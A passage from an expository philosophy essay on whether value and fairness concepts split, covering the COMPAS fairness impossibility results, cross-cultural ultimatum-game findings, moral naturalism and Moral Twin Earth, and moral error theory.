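Some philosophers of psychology nevertheless want scientists to stop using a word once it turns out to cover several different things. Paul Griffiths argued this about "emotion" in *What Emotions Really Are* (1997). Fear at the sight of a snake is a fast, automatic response that humans share with other animals, while guilt and envy can last for years and depend on complicated thoughts about other people. Griffiths concluded that a scientist who studies one kind learns little about the other, so psychologists have no use for a general category of emotion. He compared it to the ancient category of "superlunary" things, meaning everything beyond the moon, which exist but which astronomers have no theory of as a group.

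The narrower categories may not survive either. *Carving joints into nature* (Dubova and Goldstone, 2023) reports the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett's view that a century of searching for the physical signs of "core emotions" such as fear and anger has been futile. She recommends describing emotional states by their positions along several dimensions instead. Dubova and Goldstone add that scientists rarely run studies to look for differences *within* an accepted category. A concept may therefore seem unified mainly because nobody has tried to divide it.

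Machery, who also doubts that life can be defined, has argued since 2005 that psychologists should drop the word "concept". Someone's concept of a dog might be a summary of what dogs are typically like, a set of memories of particular dogs, or a small theory of why dogs behave as they do. Machery thinks people have all three and use them in different tasks, and that the three have little in common. Löhr (2023) notes in *Are concepts a natural kind?* that this proposal has met much opposition, partly from people who consider the word indispensable to the study of thought and language.

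Jennifer Corns makes a similar case about pain in *The Complex Reality of Pain* (2020). So many bodily and mental mechanisms contribute to each pain, in such varied combinations, that she doubts scientists can explain or predict much about pain in general. She still accepts that people are in pain, and she would leave the everyday concept as it is. If she is right, doctors may need different theories for burns, migraines and backaches, but patients can still call all three pain.

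None of these three denies that the word applies to anything. Ramsey, in *What Eliminative Materialism Isn’t*, therefore objects to calling such proposals "eliminativism". He finds it ironic that people who insist on separating unlike things give their own view the same label as the claim that beliefs do not exist.

### When to give up a word that has split

The philosophers Henry Taylor and Peter Vickers expect most scientific concepts to split eventually. In their account, people first look for a definition that fits every case, but they find a counterexample to each proposal. They then begin to judge definitions by whether they are useful. Several usually are, because as a field grows, researchers have more kinds of things to explain than they did when the word was new. Biologists who define a species as a group that interbreeds can explain much about the evolution of birds, but they need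 another definition for organisms that reproduce without sex. "Boiled egg" has not split, and Taylor and Vickers think this is because nobody has used it for such varied theoretical purposes.

Taylor and Vickers think the case for dropping a word after it has split is stronger when the word has many theoretical uses and when an argument's conclusion depends heavily on what it means, but they don't conclude that people should always drop it. An engineer choosing a material may need to know whether it resists scratching, denting or breaking, and "hard" could mean any of the three. But she can complain about a hard chair without confusing anyone. Taylor and Vickers doubt that defining the word carefully is enough, because readers often bring their own meaning to it anyway. They also think little is lost by dropping the word, since people can say whatever matters in more specific words.

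This last claim seems right for hardness. It is less obviously right for a concept that people use to make complaints, such as fairness.

### Two ways for a risk score to be fair

Some American courts use a score called COMPAS, which estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that in Broward County, Florida, Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) examined the records of 6,150 defendants and found that both sides' figures were correct.

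Each side relied on a different standard:

- **Equal predictive value.** Of the people rated high-risk, the same share reoffend in every group.
- **Equal error rates.** Of the people who do not reoffend, the same share wrongly get a high-risk rating in every group, and of those who do reoffend, the score misses the same share.

Chouldechova showed that a score can't meet both standards if the groups reoffend at different rates, unless it makes no mistakes. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, its *base rate*. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of high-risk ratings that prove correct. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the score wrongly rates high-risk, and FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom it misses. Then

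FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

This follows from counting. The score correctly flags a fraction p(1 − FNR) of the group. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the fraction of the group wrongly flagged by the fraction who do not reoffend, 1 − p, gives the false positive rate.

Suppose the score has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, but half of one group reoffend and 30 per cent of the other do.

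| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Of these, rated high-risk | 300 | 180 |
| Wrongly rated high-risk | 200 | 120 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

In both groups, 60 per cent of the people rated high-risk reoffend. But among people who don't reoffend, those in the group with the higher reoffending rate are more than twice as likely to be rated high-risk.

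We could try to fix this by lowering the higher false positive rate to 17 per cent while keeping the PPV at 0.6. The score would then miss 74 per cent of that group's reoffenders, against 40 per cent in the other group, so the inequality would just move from false positives to false negatives. Or we could raise the lower rate to 40 per cent by wrongly flagging another 160 people in the other group. That would equalise the error rates without helping anybody, and a high-risk rating in that group would be right only 39 per cent of the time.

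In Chouldechova's data, the base rates of reoffending were 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white ones. Such figures usually count new arrests, so if the police arrest Black people more readily than white people for the same conduct, the figures exaggerate the difference in behaviour. Better data could reduce the conflict between the fairness criteria, but would remove it only if the true rates were equal.

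Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a parallel theorem for scores that give a probability instead of a yes or no. They considered three conditions. The score should be *calibrated* within each group, so that 30 per cent of the people with a score of 0.3 reoffend. Reoffenders should have the same average score, y, in both groups, and so should non-reoffenders, whose average we can call x. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so

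p = py + (1 − p)x.

Two different values of p can satisfy this equation only if y is 1 and x is 0, which means the score predicts perfectly. Otherwise the groups must have the same base rate. Kleinberg and his colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if one of those two cases nearly holds. Their theorem applies to a judge's hunches and to a computer's scores. They did not recommend giving up any particular condition.

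### Several concepts, or one with conflicting requirements

One reading of these results is that "fair" has split as "jade" did. ProPublica meant fairness in errors, Northpointe meant fairness in predictions, and each was right about the kind it meant. If so, Taylor and Vickers would have good reason to advise both sides to drop the word in this dispute, since the whole argument depends on a word with several uses, and the two sides could agree on every number without it.

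Fairness may instead be one concept with requirements that can conflict. Someone who has promised to be in two places at noon has to break a promise, but she doesn't conclude that "promise" has two meanings. This reading fits how many people react to the COMPAS case. A judge who accepts Northpointe's standard may still think that the wrongly flagged defendants have a complaint, whereas a physicist who chooses proper mass doesn't regret giving up relativistic mass. The judge's regret is some evidence that both standards belong to what she means by fairness. It isn't proof, because people can also regret losing something other than fairness, such as mercy.

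Both readings assume that each standard is a requirement of fairness. The philosopher Brian Hedden denies this in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*. He imagines people who each receive a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and who then go at random into one of two rooms. A predictor reads each label and predicts heads if the chance is above one half. Hedden thinks this predictor is perfectly fair, since it ignores the rooms and uses exactly the right information. But suppose the coins are distributed as follows and land heads at the rates on their labels.

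| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of heads on the coins | 12 coins at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 coins at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Predictions of heads that prove correct | 75% | 60% |

The error rates differ even though the base rates are the same, because the coins in room B are harder to predict. The predictive value also differs, so Northpointe's standard fails along with ProPublica's. Of the eleven standards Hedden considers, only calibration within groups survives. If he is right, most of the conditions in the theorems were never requirements of fairness, so the theorems do not reveal a conflict within it. He adds that a fair prediction can still lead to an unfair decision, and that the remedy may then be to change how courts use the score or to reform the conditions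 in which people live.

Critics have questioned how closely the coins resemble defendants. One reply, summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, points out that most real systems predict what one person will do from data about many others. Unlike the coins, defendants aren't labelled with their individual chances, so the other standards might still be necessary in some of these cases. Hedden accepts that his example is unrealistic, but argues that one fair case is enough to show that a standard is not *always* necessary. That is true, but the example leaves open whether unequal errors are unfair to people whose group has suffered real oppression, because the people in room B have suffered none.

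Calibration has critics too. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, argues that in ordinary hiring we do not think a lack of calibration makes a decision unfairly biased, and he finds it hard to see why algorithms should be different. The usual argument for calibration is that a score should mean the same thing for everyone, but a score that is calibrated for Black and white defendants may be badly calibrated for young and old defendants. No score could be calibrated within every group unless it predicted perfectly, since one group consists of the people who will in fact reoffend. Defenders of calibration therefore have to make a moral judgement about which groups matter.

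*Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022), by Loi and Heitz, takes the middle position that a failure of calibration is unfair in some settings and not in others. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), who complain that the genre of much of this work is "tragedy", look for a compromise. They propose a weaker condition that every calibrated score meets and that is compatible with equal error rates even in nontrivial cases. They do not claim that meeting it is enough to make a score fair. Philosophers are thus still trying to find out what fairness requires here, which they would have little reason to do if they thought the word had simply split into several concepts.

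### What people count as a fair offer

These arguments all come from a few universities, and people elsewhere may mean something else by fairness. Economists have tested this indirectly with the *ultimatum game*. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money with a stranger. If the stranger accepts, both get their shares; otherwise, neither gets anything. A purely selfish player would accept any amount, but university students refuse an offer of 20 per cent about half the time. Students making the proposal offer 40 to 45 per cent on average, and most often half.

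Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005), in *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective*, ran the game with 564 pairs of people in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers, usually with at least a day's wages at stake. Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the money among the Quichua of Ecuador and the Machiguenga of Peru to nearly three fifths in Lamalera, a whaling community in Indonesia. Machiguenga responders refused only one offer, though more than three quarters of the offers were below 30 per cent. The Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, refused 9 of the 21 offers of 20 per cent or less. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, people also turned down offers of more than half.

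Henrich and colleagues often found parallels between how a group played the game and its daily life. Lamalera's whalers divide each catch by precise rules, and in Papua New Guinea a large gift puts the receiver in the giver's debt. How much a society's people trade in markets and how much they gain by cooperating outside the family together accounted for 47 per cent of the variation in average offers between groups. Age, sex and wealth explained little. The procedure varied somewhat from place to place, and the researchers could not fully rule out that this contributed to the differences.

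The game measures behaviour, and a generous offer may come from fear of refusal. In three of the societies the researchers also ran a version in which nobody could refuse. Average offers fell to between 20 and 32 per cent, so fear of refusal probably explained some of the generosity but not all. Different offers also don't show that people have different concepts of fairness. A Gnau man who refuses an offer of 60 per cent may agree with an American student about what fairness is, but think that accepting would put him under an unfair obligation. Or he may not be thinking about fairness at all. To find out, the researchers would have to ask players what they thought of an offer as well as record whether they accepted it.

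### What someone who cares about fairness would have to decide

Suppose a judge wants to treat defendants fairly and has never distinguished the two standards. After learning of Chouldechova's result, she can choose one standard, use each for a different kind of decision, or accept some inequality in both. In the worked example, she might allow a false positive rate of 28 per cent in the group with the lower base rate. A high-risk rating would then be right 48 per cent of the time in that group and 60 per cent in the other. To decide whether this is better than the original score, she needs to know how much each kind of inequality matters, and how much it matters that 76 more people would be wrongly flagged.

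The judge's old commitment to fairness may not settle how she should weigh predictive value against error rates, because she learned the word from cases such as sharing food or taking turns, where nobody had to trade one against the other. Whether fairness is two concepts or one with conflicting requirements, she now has to choose a weighting, much as the customer who wanted jade has to decide what nephrite is worth to him. Unlike the customer, who can consult his own taste, she has to justify her choice to the people who are jailed because of it. Someone who wants to promote wellbeing could face a similar choice if that word also covers several things.

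## Moral naturalism: value terms treated like "water"

The judge might hope to learn from research one day how to weigh the two standards of fairness, as chemists learned the formula of water. *Moral naturalism*, the view that moral terms refer to natural properties, which people can study empirically, gives her some reason to hope. If it is true, "good" might refer to such a property even though people have always held many false beliefs about it. Learning more about the world would then correct those beliefs without showing that "good" refers to nothing.

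### The open question

In 1903 the English philosopher G. E. Moore published an argument that seemed to rule out naturalism. If "good" meant "pleasant", any competent speaker of English should be able to answer "Is pleasantness goodness?" as easily as "Is a bachelor an unmarried man?", a comparison Freiman (2014) makes in *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth*. But someone can understand both "good" and "pleasant", know that an evening of gloating over a rival was pleasant, and still wonder whether it was good. Moore thought that every definition of "good" in natural terms would leave a question like this open, and he concluded that "good" refers to a simple, indefinable property outside the natural world.

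Naturalists reply that "Is water H2O?" was once an open question too. Chemists in 1800 understood the word "water" and still argued about what water was. Two expressions can therefore refer to the same thing without having the same meaning. Sayre-McCord (1997), in *'Good' On Twin Earth*, adds that Kripke's and Putnam's arguments against the descriptive theory of reference are much like Moore's. Whether gold is yellow, heavy and malleable is an open question, since we could discover that we were wrong about it. But nobody infers from this that chemists can't study gold.

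This reply shows only that "good" *could* name a natural property. Naturalists still have to say which one, and how the word came to refer to it.

### Boyd's cluster of human goods

The philosopher Richard Boyd (1988), in *How to Be a Moral Realist*, tries to do both. On his version of the causal theory, a word refers to a property that *causally regulates* its use, meaning that causal processes tend, over time, to make what people say using the word approximately true of that property. For "water", these processes include people's rough ways of recognising it and their habit of deferring to chemists about hard cases.

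Boyd proposes that "good" refers to a cluster of features, and he models it on health. A healthy person typically sleeps well, fights off infections and has the energy to exercise, and each of these helps maintain the others. Doctors can therefore treat health as one property, though a healthy person may lack any one of the features. Medical research can settle some borderline cases, but Boyd expects others to stay unsettled even when all the facts are known.

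Boyd suggests that human goods form a similar cluster. People have physical and medical needs, and probably also need love and friendship, control over their own lives, cooperation with others, and art. In moderation these goods support one another, and mutual respect, education and democracy help to hold them together. Boyd counts an action or policy as good to the extent that it promotes these goods or whatever unites them. He compares balancing them to designing a car. Performance, comfort and economy can conflict, but a good design balances them, and better technology allows more of each.

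This leaves room for large errors. Most people have probably believed that morality rests on God's will. Boyd assumes for the sake of argument that it does not, and compares these people to biologists before Darwin, nearly all of whom believed that God designed plants and animals but still learned a great deal about them. He thinks people discover what is good partly through social experiments, and that they could not see how morally peculiar slavery was until they had learned from the first democracies.

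The divine right of kings is a harder case, because the interests of kings and nobles seem to have regulated what people said about it. Boyd replies that the doctrine would have been useless to kings if talk of rights had not often been connected with the needs of ordinary people. This reply is unconvincing, because accusations of witchcraft had great power over people even though there were no witches.

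Boyd claims only that his account is plausible, and he accepts that it depends on facts about human beings. If freedom, friendship and health competed more than they supported one another, there would be no unified cluster for "good" to refer to, and the concept might split. He also says little about fairness. He works with a form of *consequentialism*, the view that actions should be judged by their results, and consequentialists derive justice and obligation from the good.

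### What a better-informed self would want

Peter Railton has a similar account of what is good for one person. In *Moral Realism* he describes a traveller, Lonnie, who has an upset stomach and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who has unlimited powers of thought and imagination and knows everything about Lonnie's body, mind and situation. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids instead, so clear fluids are good for Lonnie. Sinclair (2006), in *Two Kinds of Naturalism in Ethics*, points out that Railton identifies Lonnie's good with the facts about Lonnie that explain this hypothetical wish, such as what fluids do for a dehydrated body, and not with the wish itself.

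An account like this could survive many scientific discoveries, because Lonnie-Plus would know about them and adjust his wishes for Lonnie. It is more vulnerable to discoveries about desire itself. If neuroscientists concluded that nobody has desires, as the Churchlands thought they might, Railton could no longer explain a person's good by what a better-informed version of that person would want.

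Railton also distinguishes reductions that *vindicate* a concept from reductions that *eliminate* it. When chemists reduced water to H2O, they gave people more reason to believe in water. In the 1960s, Soviet chemists reported a syrupy form of water, later called polywater. Other chemists traced its odd properties to impurities in ordinary water, which left no reason to believe in polywater. Chemists explained both in terms of ordinary molecules, so even if someone reduces wellbeing to natural facts, we still have to ask whether the reduction vindicates the concept or eliminates it.

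As Sinclair describes Railton's test for a vindication, the new definition must capture most of the intuitive force of the old concept, including the truisms people accept about it, and must name a property that helps to explain what we observe. The test allows some revision. If the truisms conflict, a definition may drop some, provided it makes the best sense of what the concept does for us. Railton calls his account of moral rightness "tolerably revisionist". But the test sets no exact limit on revision, so his hedonist, who gives up the idea that reason requires people to pursue their own good, and the hedonist's critic could both claim to have passed it.

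### Moral Twin Earth

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons argue that "good" does not behave like "water". In *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step* (1996), they attribute the comparison between the two words to Boyd, Railton and David Brink, and think it turns moral realism into relativism.

Suppose XYZ, the liquid on Putnam's Twin Earth, contains no hydrogen. If a visitor from Earth says "water contains hydrogen" and a local says "water contains no hydrogen", they aren't disagreeing, because each is right about a different liquid. Horgan and Timmons imagine another planet, Moral Twin Earth, where people use "good" and "right" much as we do, to praise, to blame and to decide how to act. But different properties regulate the words on the two planets. On Earth, for example, "right" might track whatever produces the most happiness, while on Moral Twin Earth it tracks conformity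 to certain rules.

Now suppose a visitor from Earth says that it would be right to break a promise, because everyone will be happier, and a local says it would be wrong. On the causal theory both may be speaking the truth, since one is talking about happiness and the other about rules. Horgan and Timmons think this is clearly mistaken, because the two disagree about whether to break the promise. They conclude that "right" on the other planet translates our word because people there use it to guide action as we do, whatever property regulates its use.

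One possible reply is that the story leaves out how the two communities would respond to new evidence about human needs. Boyd holds that we recognise moral words in a foreign language by looking for discussions of human goods and harms. If both communities respond to such evidence, the same cluster may regulate both vocabularies, even though their current moral theories differ. Väyrynen, in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, also argues that Boyd's theory can avoid the objection. But Horgan and Timmons could add to the story that the difference would last however much both communities learned.

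Sayre-McCord keeps the comparison with water but uses moral theory to settle which things count as the same kind. Two liquids may both be at 60 °F, but we ignore this when we ask whether both are water, because chemistry determines which likeness matters. For "good", he argues, the likeness that matters is moral, and the best moral theory determines what it is. Pleasure on one planet and satisfied desires on the other might then belong to the same *moral kind*, even if psychologists would class them separately. He sees the same pattern on Earth, where utilitarians judge institutions by overall happiness and egalitarians judge them by equal distribution. We still take them to be arguing about justice, because we think both are responding to examples of it. If a community used "just" only for its existing rules, however unjust they were, we would doubt that its members were talking about justice.

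This preserves the disagreement, but on Sayre-McCord's view scientists could not vindicate moral terms alone, and a moral term could still fail as "phlogiston" did. Jeremy Bentham called talk of rights "nonsense upon stilts", and he would have been correct if the best moral theory had no place for rights. A new ontology would therefore affect moral concepts only by changing what moral theorists had reason to believe. In this respect, moral concepts are less like the concepts that chemists and physicists revised.

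Dunaway (2013), in *Realism and Fundamentality in Ethics and Elsewhere*, offers a different reply based on *reference magnetism*, David Lewis and Theodore Sider's idea that words tend to refer to more fundamental properties. Everything we have called green so far also fits the description "green until the year 2100 and blue afterwards". On this view, "green" still refers to plain green because that property is more fundamental. If moral properties are highly fundamental too, "right" could refer to the same one on both planets, and at least one community would have false beliefs about it. However, a loose cluster of human needs like Boyd's doesn't look especially fundamental. Dunaway allows that fundamentality comes in degrees, but a sceptic about morality has no reason to grant that moral properties are very fundamental.

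We may know what moral words refer to and still not know what to do. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) describes a visitor to Moral Twin Earth who knows both what is right and what is "right" in the local sense, but still has to decide which to consult. A chemist who knew all about H2O and XYZ would face no similar question.

### What people think about the two planets

Horgan and Timmons rely on readers to share their sense that the two communities disagree. Park (2018), in *Moral Twin Earth*, tested this by giving people a simplified version of the story and asking whether the two speakers were talking about the same thing or different things.

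| Participants | Same thing | Different things | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 116 people in the United States | 28% | 70% | 2% |
| 102 people in Singapore | 38% | 62% | 0% |
| 53 people with doctorates in philosophy | 40% | 41% | 19% |

Most lay people gave the answer the causal theory predicts, and the philosophers were evenly split. Park published these figures on a blog while he was still trying to replicate them. He also asked about reference rather than disagreement. People may think two speakers are talking about different properties but still disagreeing about whether to break the promise. If the majority is right, the result supports Boyd's theory of reference but leaves him with the relativism that Horgan and Timmons predicted for such cases.

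The argument also depends on people treating "water" as Putnam did. *A dose of reality for moral twin earth* (Wisdom, 2021) presents evidence that English speakers agree less about words like "water" than Horgan and Timmons require, which fits what Tobia and colleagues found. The contrast between "good" and "water" may therefore be weaker than it first seemed.

Sinhababu, in *One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases*, tries to make the objection without relying on anyone's sense of disagreement. In his cases, one person recognises that her moral beliefs don't, or might not, match the facts that supposedly determine what they are about, but she keeps the beliefs. We might imagine a woman who learns that her use of "wrong" has always tracked what her neighbours disapprove of. She would probably not conclude that cruelty is wrong only because they disapprove of it.

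### Whether wrongness explains anything

Water rusts iron and drowns people whether or not anyone has a word for it. Railton wants moral properties to explain things in the same way. For example, he wants them to explain the discontent in an imagined society that discounts one group's interests. Sinclair argues that wrongness does not explain this discontent.

Sinclair reads Railton as saying that an arrangement is wrong if fully informed, rational people who counted everyone's interests equally would disapprove of it. Its wrongness might then be its tendency to attract their disapproval. But hardly anyone meets those conditions, and this disapproval can't cause a riot if nobody feels it.

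Wrongness might instead be whatever feature of the arrangement would draw the disapproval, such as discounting a group's interests. If "discounting" interests means leaving them unsatisfied, it can explain unrest, but it isn't the same as wrongness, because people's interests conflict and even the best arrangement leaves some unsatisfied. If it means ignoring interests when making decisions, it may well be wrong, but it need not cause unrest. Lawmakers in a rich society might think only of high earners and still happen to satisfy everyone. Sinclair argues that combining the two meanings doesn't help, because people whose interests go unmet will take little comfort from hearing that somebody considered them.

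This last step is doubtful. Psychologists such as Tom Tyler have found that people accept unwelcome decisions more readily when they think the procedure was fair. Sinclair could answer that people's *belief* that the procedure was fair explains this, whether or not it was.

His objection does less damage to wellbeing and harm than to fairness. He grants that unmet interests explain unrest, and Railton equates a person's interests with what is good for that person. So Railton can still say that a group rebels because things are going badly for its members, even if he can't say it rebels because they are being wronged.

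Sinclair thinks naturalists could require only that moral properties sometimes explain people's moral judgements. Someone might believe an act is right, for example, because they learn that fully informed people would approve of it. This would let "right" refer to something natural, but people would have fewer ways to check their claims about it. Chemists who disagreed about water could weigh it, freeze it or pass a current through it, but there is no such independent test for a property that affects the world only through people's judgements about it.

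## Moral error theory: value terms treated like "phlogiston"

The Australian philosopher John Mackie thought that "wrong" refers to nothing, whereas naturalists assume it refers to something and try to find out what. His book *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) opens, "There are no objective values". He called his view *error theory*. It holds that people who call an action wrong are trying to state a fact and failing, much as Stahl's followers failed when they said that phlogiston was escaping from a flame.

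Joyce (2001), in *The Myth of Morality*, divides the argument into two steps:

- **The conceptual step.** To call an action morally wrong is to say, among other things, that everyone has a reason not to do it, whatever they want.
- **The substantive step.** Nobody has reasons of that kind.

According to moral error theory, no action is morally wrong. An error theorist can still hate cruelty and want murderers in prison. She can also accept some sentences that contain the word "wrong", since "many Victorians thought gambling wrong" may be as true as "Stahl believed in phlogiston".

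Both steps assume that moral claims are attempts to state facts. The English philosopher A. J. Ayer denied this in 1936. He thought that someone who says "stealing is wrong" only expresses disapproval. On this view, the speaker states no fact and so can't be in error. Joyce replies that people treat moral claims as true or false, argue about them and draw conclusions from them. He adds that we would be appalled if a member of a hospital ethics committee gave her judgements as hurrahs and grunts.

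Some advice depends on what a person wants. If we tell a man that he should catch the noon train and he then decides not to go home, we withdraw the advice. But if he is cruel to someone, we don't withdraw our criticism when he says that he enjoys cruelty. Philippa Foot, the British philosopher who drew this contrast, pointed out that etiquette works like moral criticism here. Its rules require a third-person reply to a letter written in the third person, even from someone who finds the rule silly. Yet nobody thinks he is irrational to ignore it. Error theorists hold that people claim more for morality than for etiquette, namely that a cruel man has a real reason to stop even if stopping would serve nothing he cares about.

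### Mackie's case against binding requirements

Mackie argued for the substantive step partly from the variety of moral codes. He thought people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, not the other way round. Scientists also disagree, but usually because they lack evidence about something that exists independently of their opinions. A critic can reply that societies share a few basic principles and apply them in different circumstances. Mackie found this only partly convincing, because people often condemn an act immediately, without deriving the verdict from any principle.

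Mackie's better-known argument is that binding requirements would be very strange. A good car meets the requirements of drivers, and a good chess move meets those of someone trying to win. On Joyce's account of Mackie's view, a moral use of "good" refers to requirements that nobody makes and that apply even to a man who cares about no one. Mackie asked how such a requirement could be connected with ordinary facts. If some boys torment a cat for fun, people say that this is wrong *because* it is cruel, but it is hard to say what the "because" stands for. He also asked how anyone could detect the requirement, since we can see and hear that the cat is in pain but have no obvious way to perceive what we are required to do about it. Later error theorists, including Joyce, have relied mostly on how strange it would be for a requirement to bind people regardless of what they care about.

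Opponents answer that people accept other requirements that don't depend on what anyone wants. Someone who has seen overwhelming evidence that the earth is round, for example, ought to believe it. If Mackie's argument worked against moral reasons, it might also work against reasons for belief, and then nobody could have a reason to believe the error theory. An error theorist can say that evidence matters to us because nearly all of us want true beliefs. That makes reasons for belief depend on what people want, which many philosophers find as hard to accept as Mackie's conclusion.

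Mackie also had to explain why people believe in binding requirements if there are none. He suggested that the belief arises because people leave out the desires behind their demands. Almost everyone wants their neighbours not to steal, but they say "you must not steal" instead of "we want you not to steal", and in time the demand seems to come from nobody in particular. Other error theorists use natural selection to explain the belief.

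### Joyce's translation test

The conceptual step requires a way to tell which beliefs are essential to a concept. Joyce begins with *tapu*, the Polynesian concept behind the English word "taboo". Something tapu carried a kind of pollution that could spread by touch and could often be removed by ritual washing. A European explorer who didn't believe in this pollution would have to say that nothing is tapu. He could not translate the word as "morally forbidden" and conclude that he and the islanders disagreed only about which acts were forbidden. The islanders' agreement about which things were tapu doesn't show that they were right, since chemists also agreed that phlogiston escaped from every flame.

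Joyce imagines that we meet people who use the word "schmogiston" to explain burning and rusting. The word seems to mean the same as our "phlogiston", but they deny that schmogiston leaves a burning body. If this denial alone would stop us translating "schmogiston" as "phlogiston", then the belief that phlogiston escapes during burning is non-negotiable. In some cases no single belief is non-negotiable. We might accept the translation if the speakers rejected any two of three central beliefs but refuse it if they rejected all three.

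The test gives the right result for water. In 1785 an English chemist who thought water was an element would still have translated Lavoisier's *eau* as "water", although Lavoisier thought it was a compound. The belief that water is an element was therefore negotiable.

Joyce doesn't claim the test will settle every case, because we may not know what we would do with a strange word. The participants who contradicted themselves about the catoblepas might be just as undecided about translating the word.

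### "Wrong", "harm" and "wellbeing"

To try the test on "wrong", we can imagine people who call murder and theft "schmong", punish them, and teach their children to avoid them. But they think a man who cares about nobody has no reason to avoid schmong acts, just as someone who doesn't play chess has no reason to follow its rules. Joyce would refuse to translate "schmong" as "wrong". Another translator might use "wrong" and add that these people have an unusual theory of wrongness.

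"Harm" gives a clearer result. Suppose the same people have a word for what happens to someone who breaks a leg or swallows lead, and they think that a callous man has no reason to avoid doing this to others. Most translators would readily translate the word as "harm". A torturer knows that he is harming his victim and may do it for that reason, so the concept of harm can't include the idea that everyone has a reason not to harm people. Much the same is true of wellbeing, since an envious man can see that his rival is doing well and wish that he weren't.

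The error theorist's argument therefore has less force against harm and wellbeing than against wrongness. Mackie accepted that many evaluations are true relative to a standard, as Finlay (2008) emphasises in *The Error in the Error Theory*. Some scholars doubt that Mackie held the error theory at all. Berker (2019) argues against that reading in *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist*, and Lossau notes in *Mackie and the Meaning of Moral Terms* that Mackie never says without qualification that moral statements can't be true.

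Some claims about harm imply that a person's own good gives him reasons to act, whatever he wants. For example, we might insist that a smoker who knows the risks and doesn't care about his old age still has a reason to stop. An error theorist would reject this but could agree that smoking damages his lungs and will probably shorten his life.

Fairness is closer to wrongness. An error theorist can agree that dealing from the bottom of the pack is unfair by the rules of poker. But a defendant who calls a risk score unfair usually means more than that it breaks a rule some people have adopted. He thinks the court has a reason to change the score, whether or not the court cares.

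### The comparison with motion

Finlay accepts the substantive step but disputes the conceptual one. For most of history, he says, people thought of motion as absolute: a thing either moved or it did not. We now think a thing moves only relative to something else. A ship anchored near the equator is at rest relative to the seabed, while the turning earth carries it round at about 465 metres per second. Finlay imagines an ancient mariner who watches two ships and says the anchored one has stayed still and the other has drifted. The mariner is right, even if he would have insisted that motion is absolute.

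Finlay thinks moral judgements work in the same way. Someone who calls a murder wrong is judging it by some end or standard, such as preventing suffering, and the murder does conflict with that standard. If she also believes that the standard has authority over everyone, her statement is still true, but she holds a false theory about it.

Joyce had already considered motion and thought it was different from morality. He argued that few people had ever considered that motion might be relative, whereas people have always known that some values are relative and have denied that moral values are among them. He also thought that people could stop believing in absolute motion and still talk about movement much as before, but that talk of moral rightness would lose its point without absolute authority.

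Finlay answers that we often leave out a standard because everyone present shares it. A rugby captain does not begin each instruction with "if you want to score". Most moral arguments, too, are between people who share basic concerns. Opponents of abortion, for example, try to show that a fetus is an innocent person because they assume the other side already thinks killing innocent people is wrong. On this view, the fact that people state moral claims without conditions is poor evidence that they mean something absolute.

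*Errors upon Errors* (Finlay, 2010) answers a reply from Joyce, who uses the example of a judge at the Nuremberg trials. Joyce argues that if the judge had told the Nazis their acts were wrong "according to our standards", he would have said far too little. Finlay agrees but explains why differently. He argues that by leaving the standard unstated, the judge demands that everyone respect it, and that calling the standard "ours" would weaken the demand. The judge also need not be talking about his own standards, since the Nazis' acts were wrong relative to the end of general human wellbeing, whatever standards anyone held.

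That is a good answer to the charge of self-absorption, but it leaves Finlay with the problem of Moral Twin Earth. If a Nazi says his acts were right relative to the greatness of Germany, he and the judge might both be telling the truth. Finlay can still say they conflict, because each demands that the other adopt his end, but the judge presumably also thinks the Nazi is *mistaken*.

Finlay tests whether a feature is essential to a concept by asking whether we would still apply the concept without it. If a woman's enemies keep falling ill but she has no supernatural powers, everyone agrees that she isn't a witch, so the powers are essential. Finlay thinks we would still call a murderer's acts wrong even if he truly had no reason to stop, and concludes that a reason binding on everyone is not essential to wrongness. Joyce finds it odd to call a murder morally unacceptable and then add that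 the murderer had no reason to refrain. Finlay attributes the oddness to our dislike of ever saying that a murderer had no such reason. Readers who share Finlay's reaction will think that "wrong" resembles "motion", while those who share Joyce's will think that it resembles "witch". Neither philosopher has evidence about how most people would react.

In *Dispositional Theories of Value*, a symposium with Lewis and Johnston, Michael Smith gives some support to Joyce's side. Someone who grew up in Leningrad may love the city, but it would be absurd for her to disapprove of a Berliner who loves Berlin. If caring about justice were like loving a city, Smith argues, we could dislike people who care only for themselves, but we could not think they were mistaken. He concludes that we take moral requirements to be requirements of reason. Someone who agrees with Finlay might answer that we can oppose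 selfish people, and stop them, without believing they have reasoned badly.

### A name that nothing fully deserves

David Lewis took a middle position. He thought that a word can refer to something that only roughly fits its description. In his part of the symposium, he proposed that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it after imagining it as fully as possible. To value a thing, in his sense, is to want to want it. An addict who craves a drug but wishes he didn't crave it does not value the drug.

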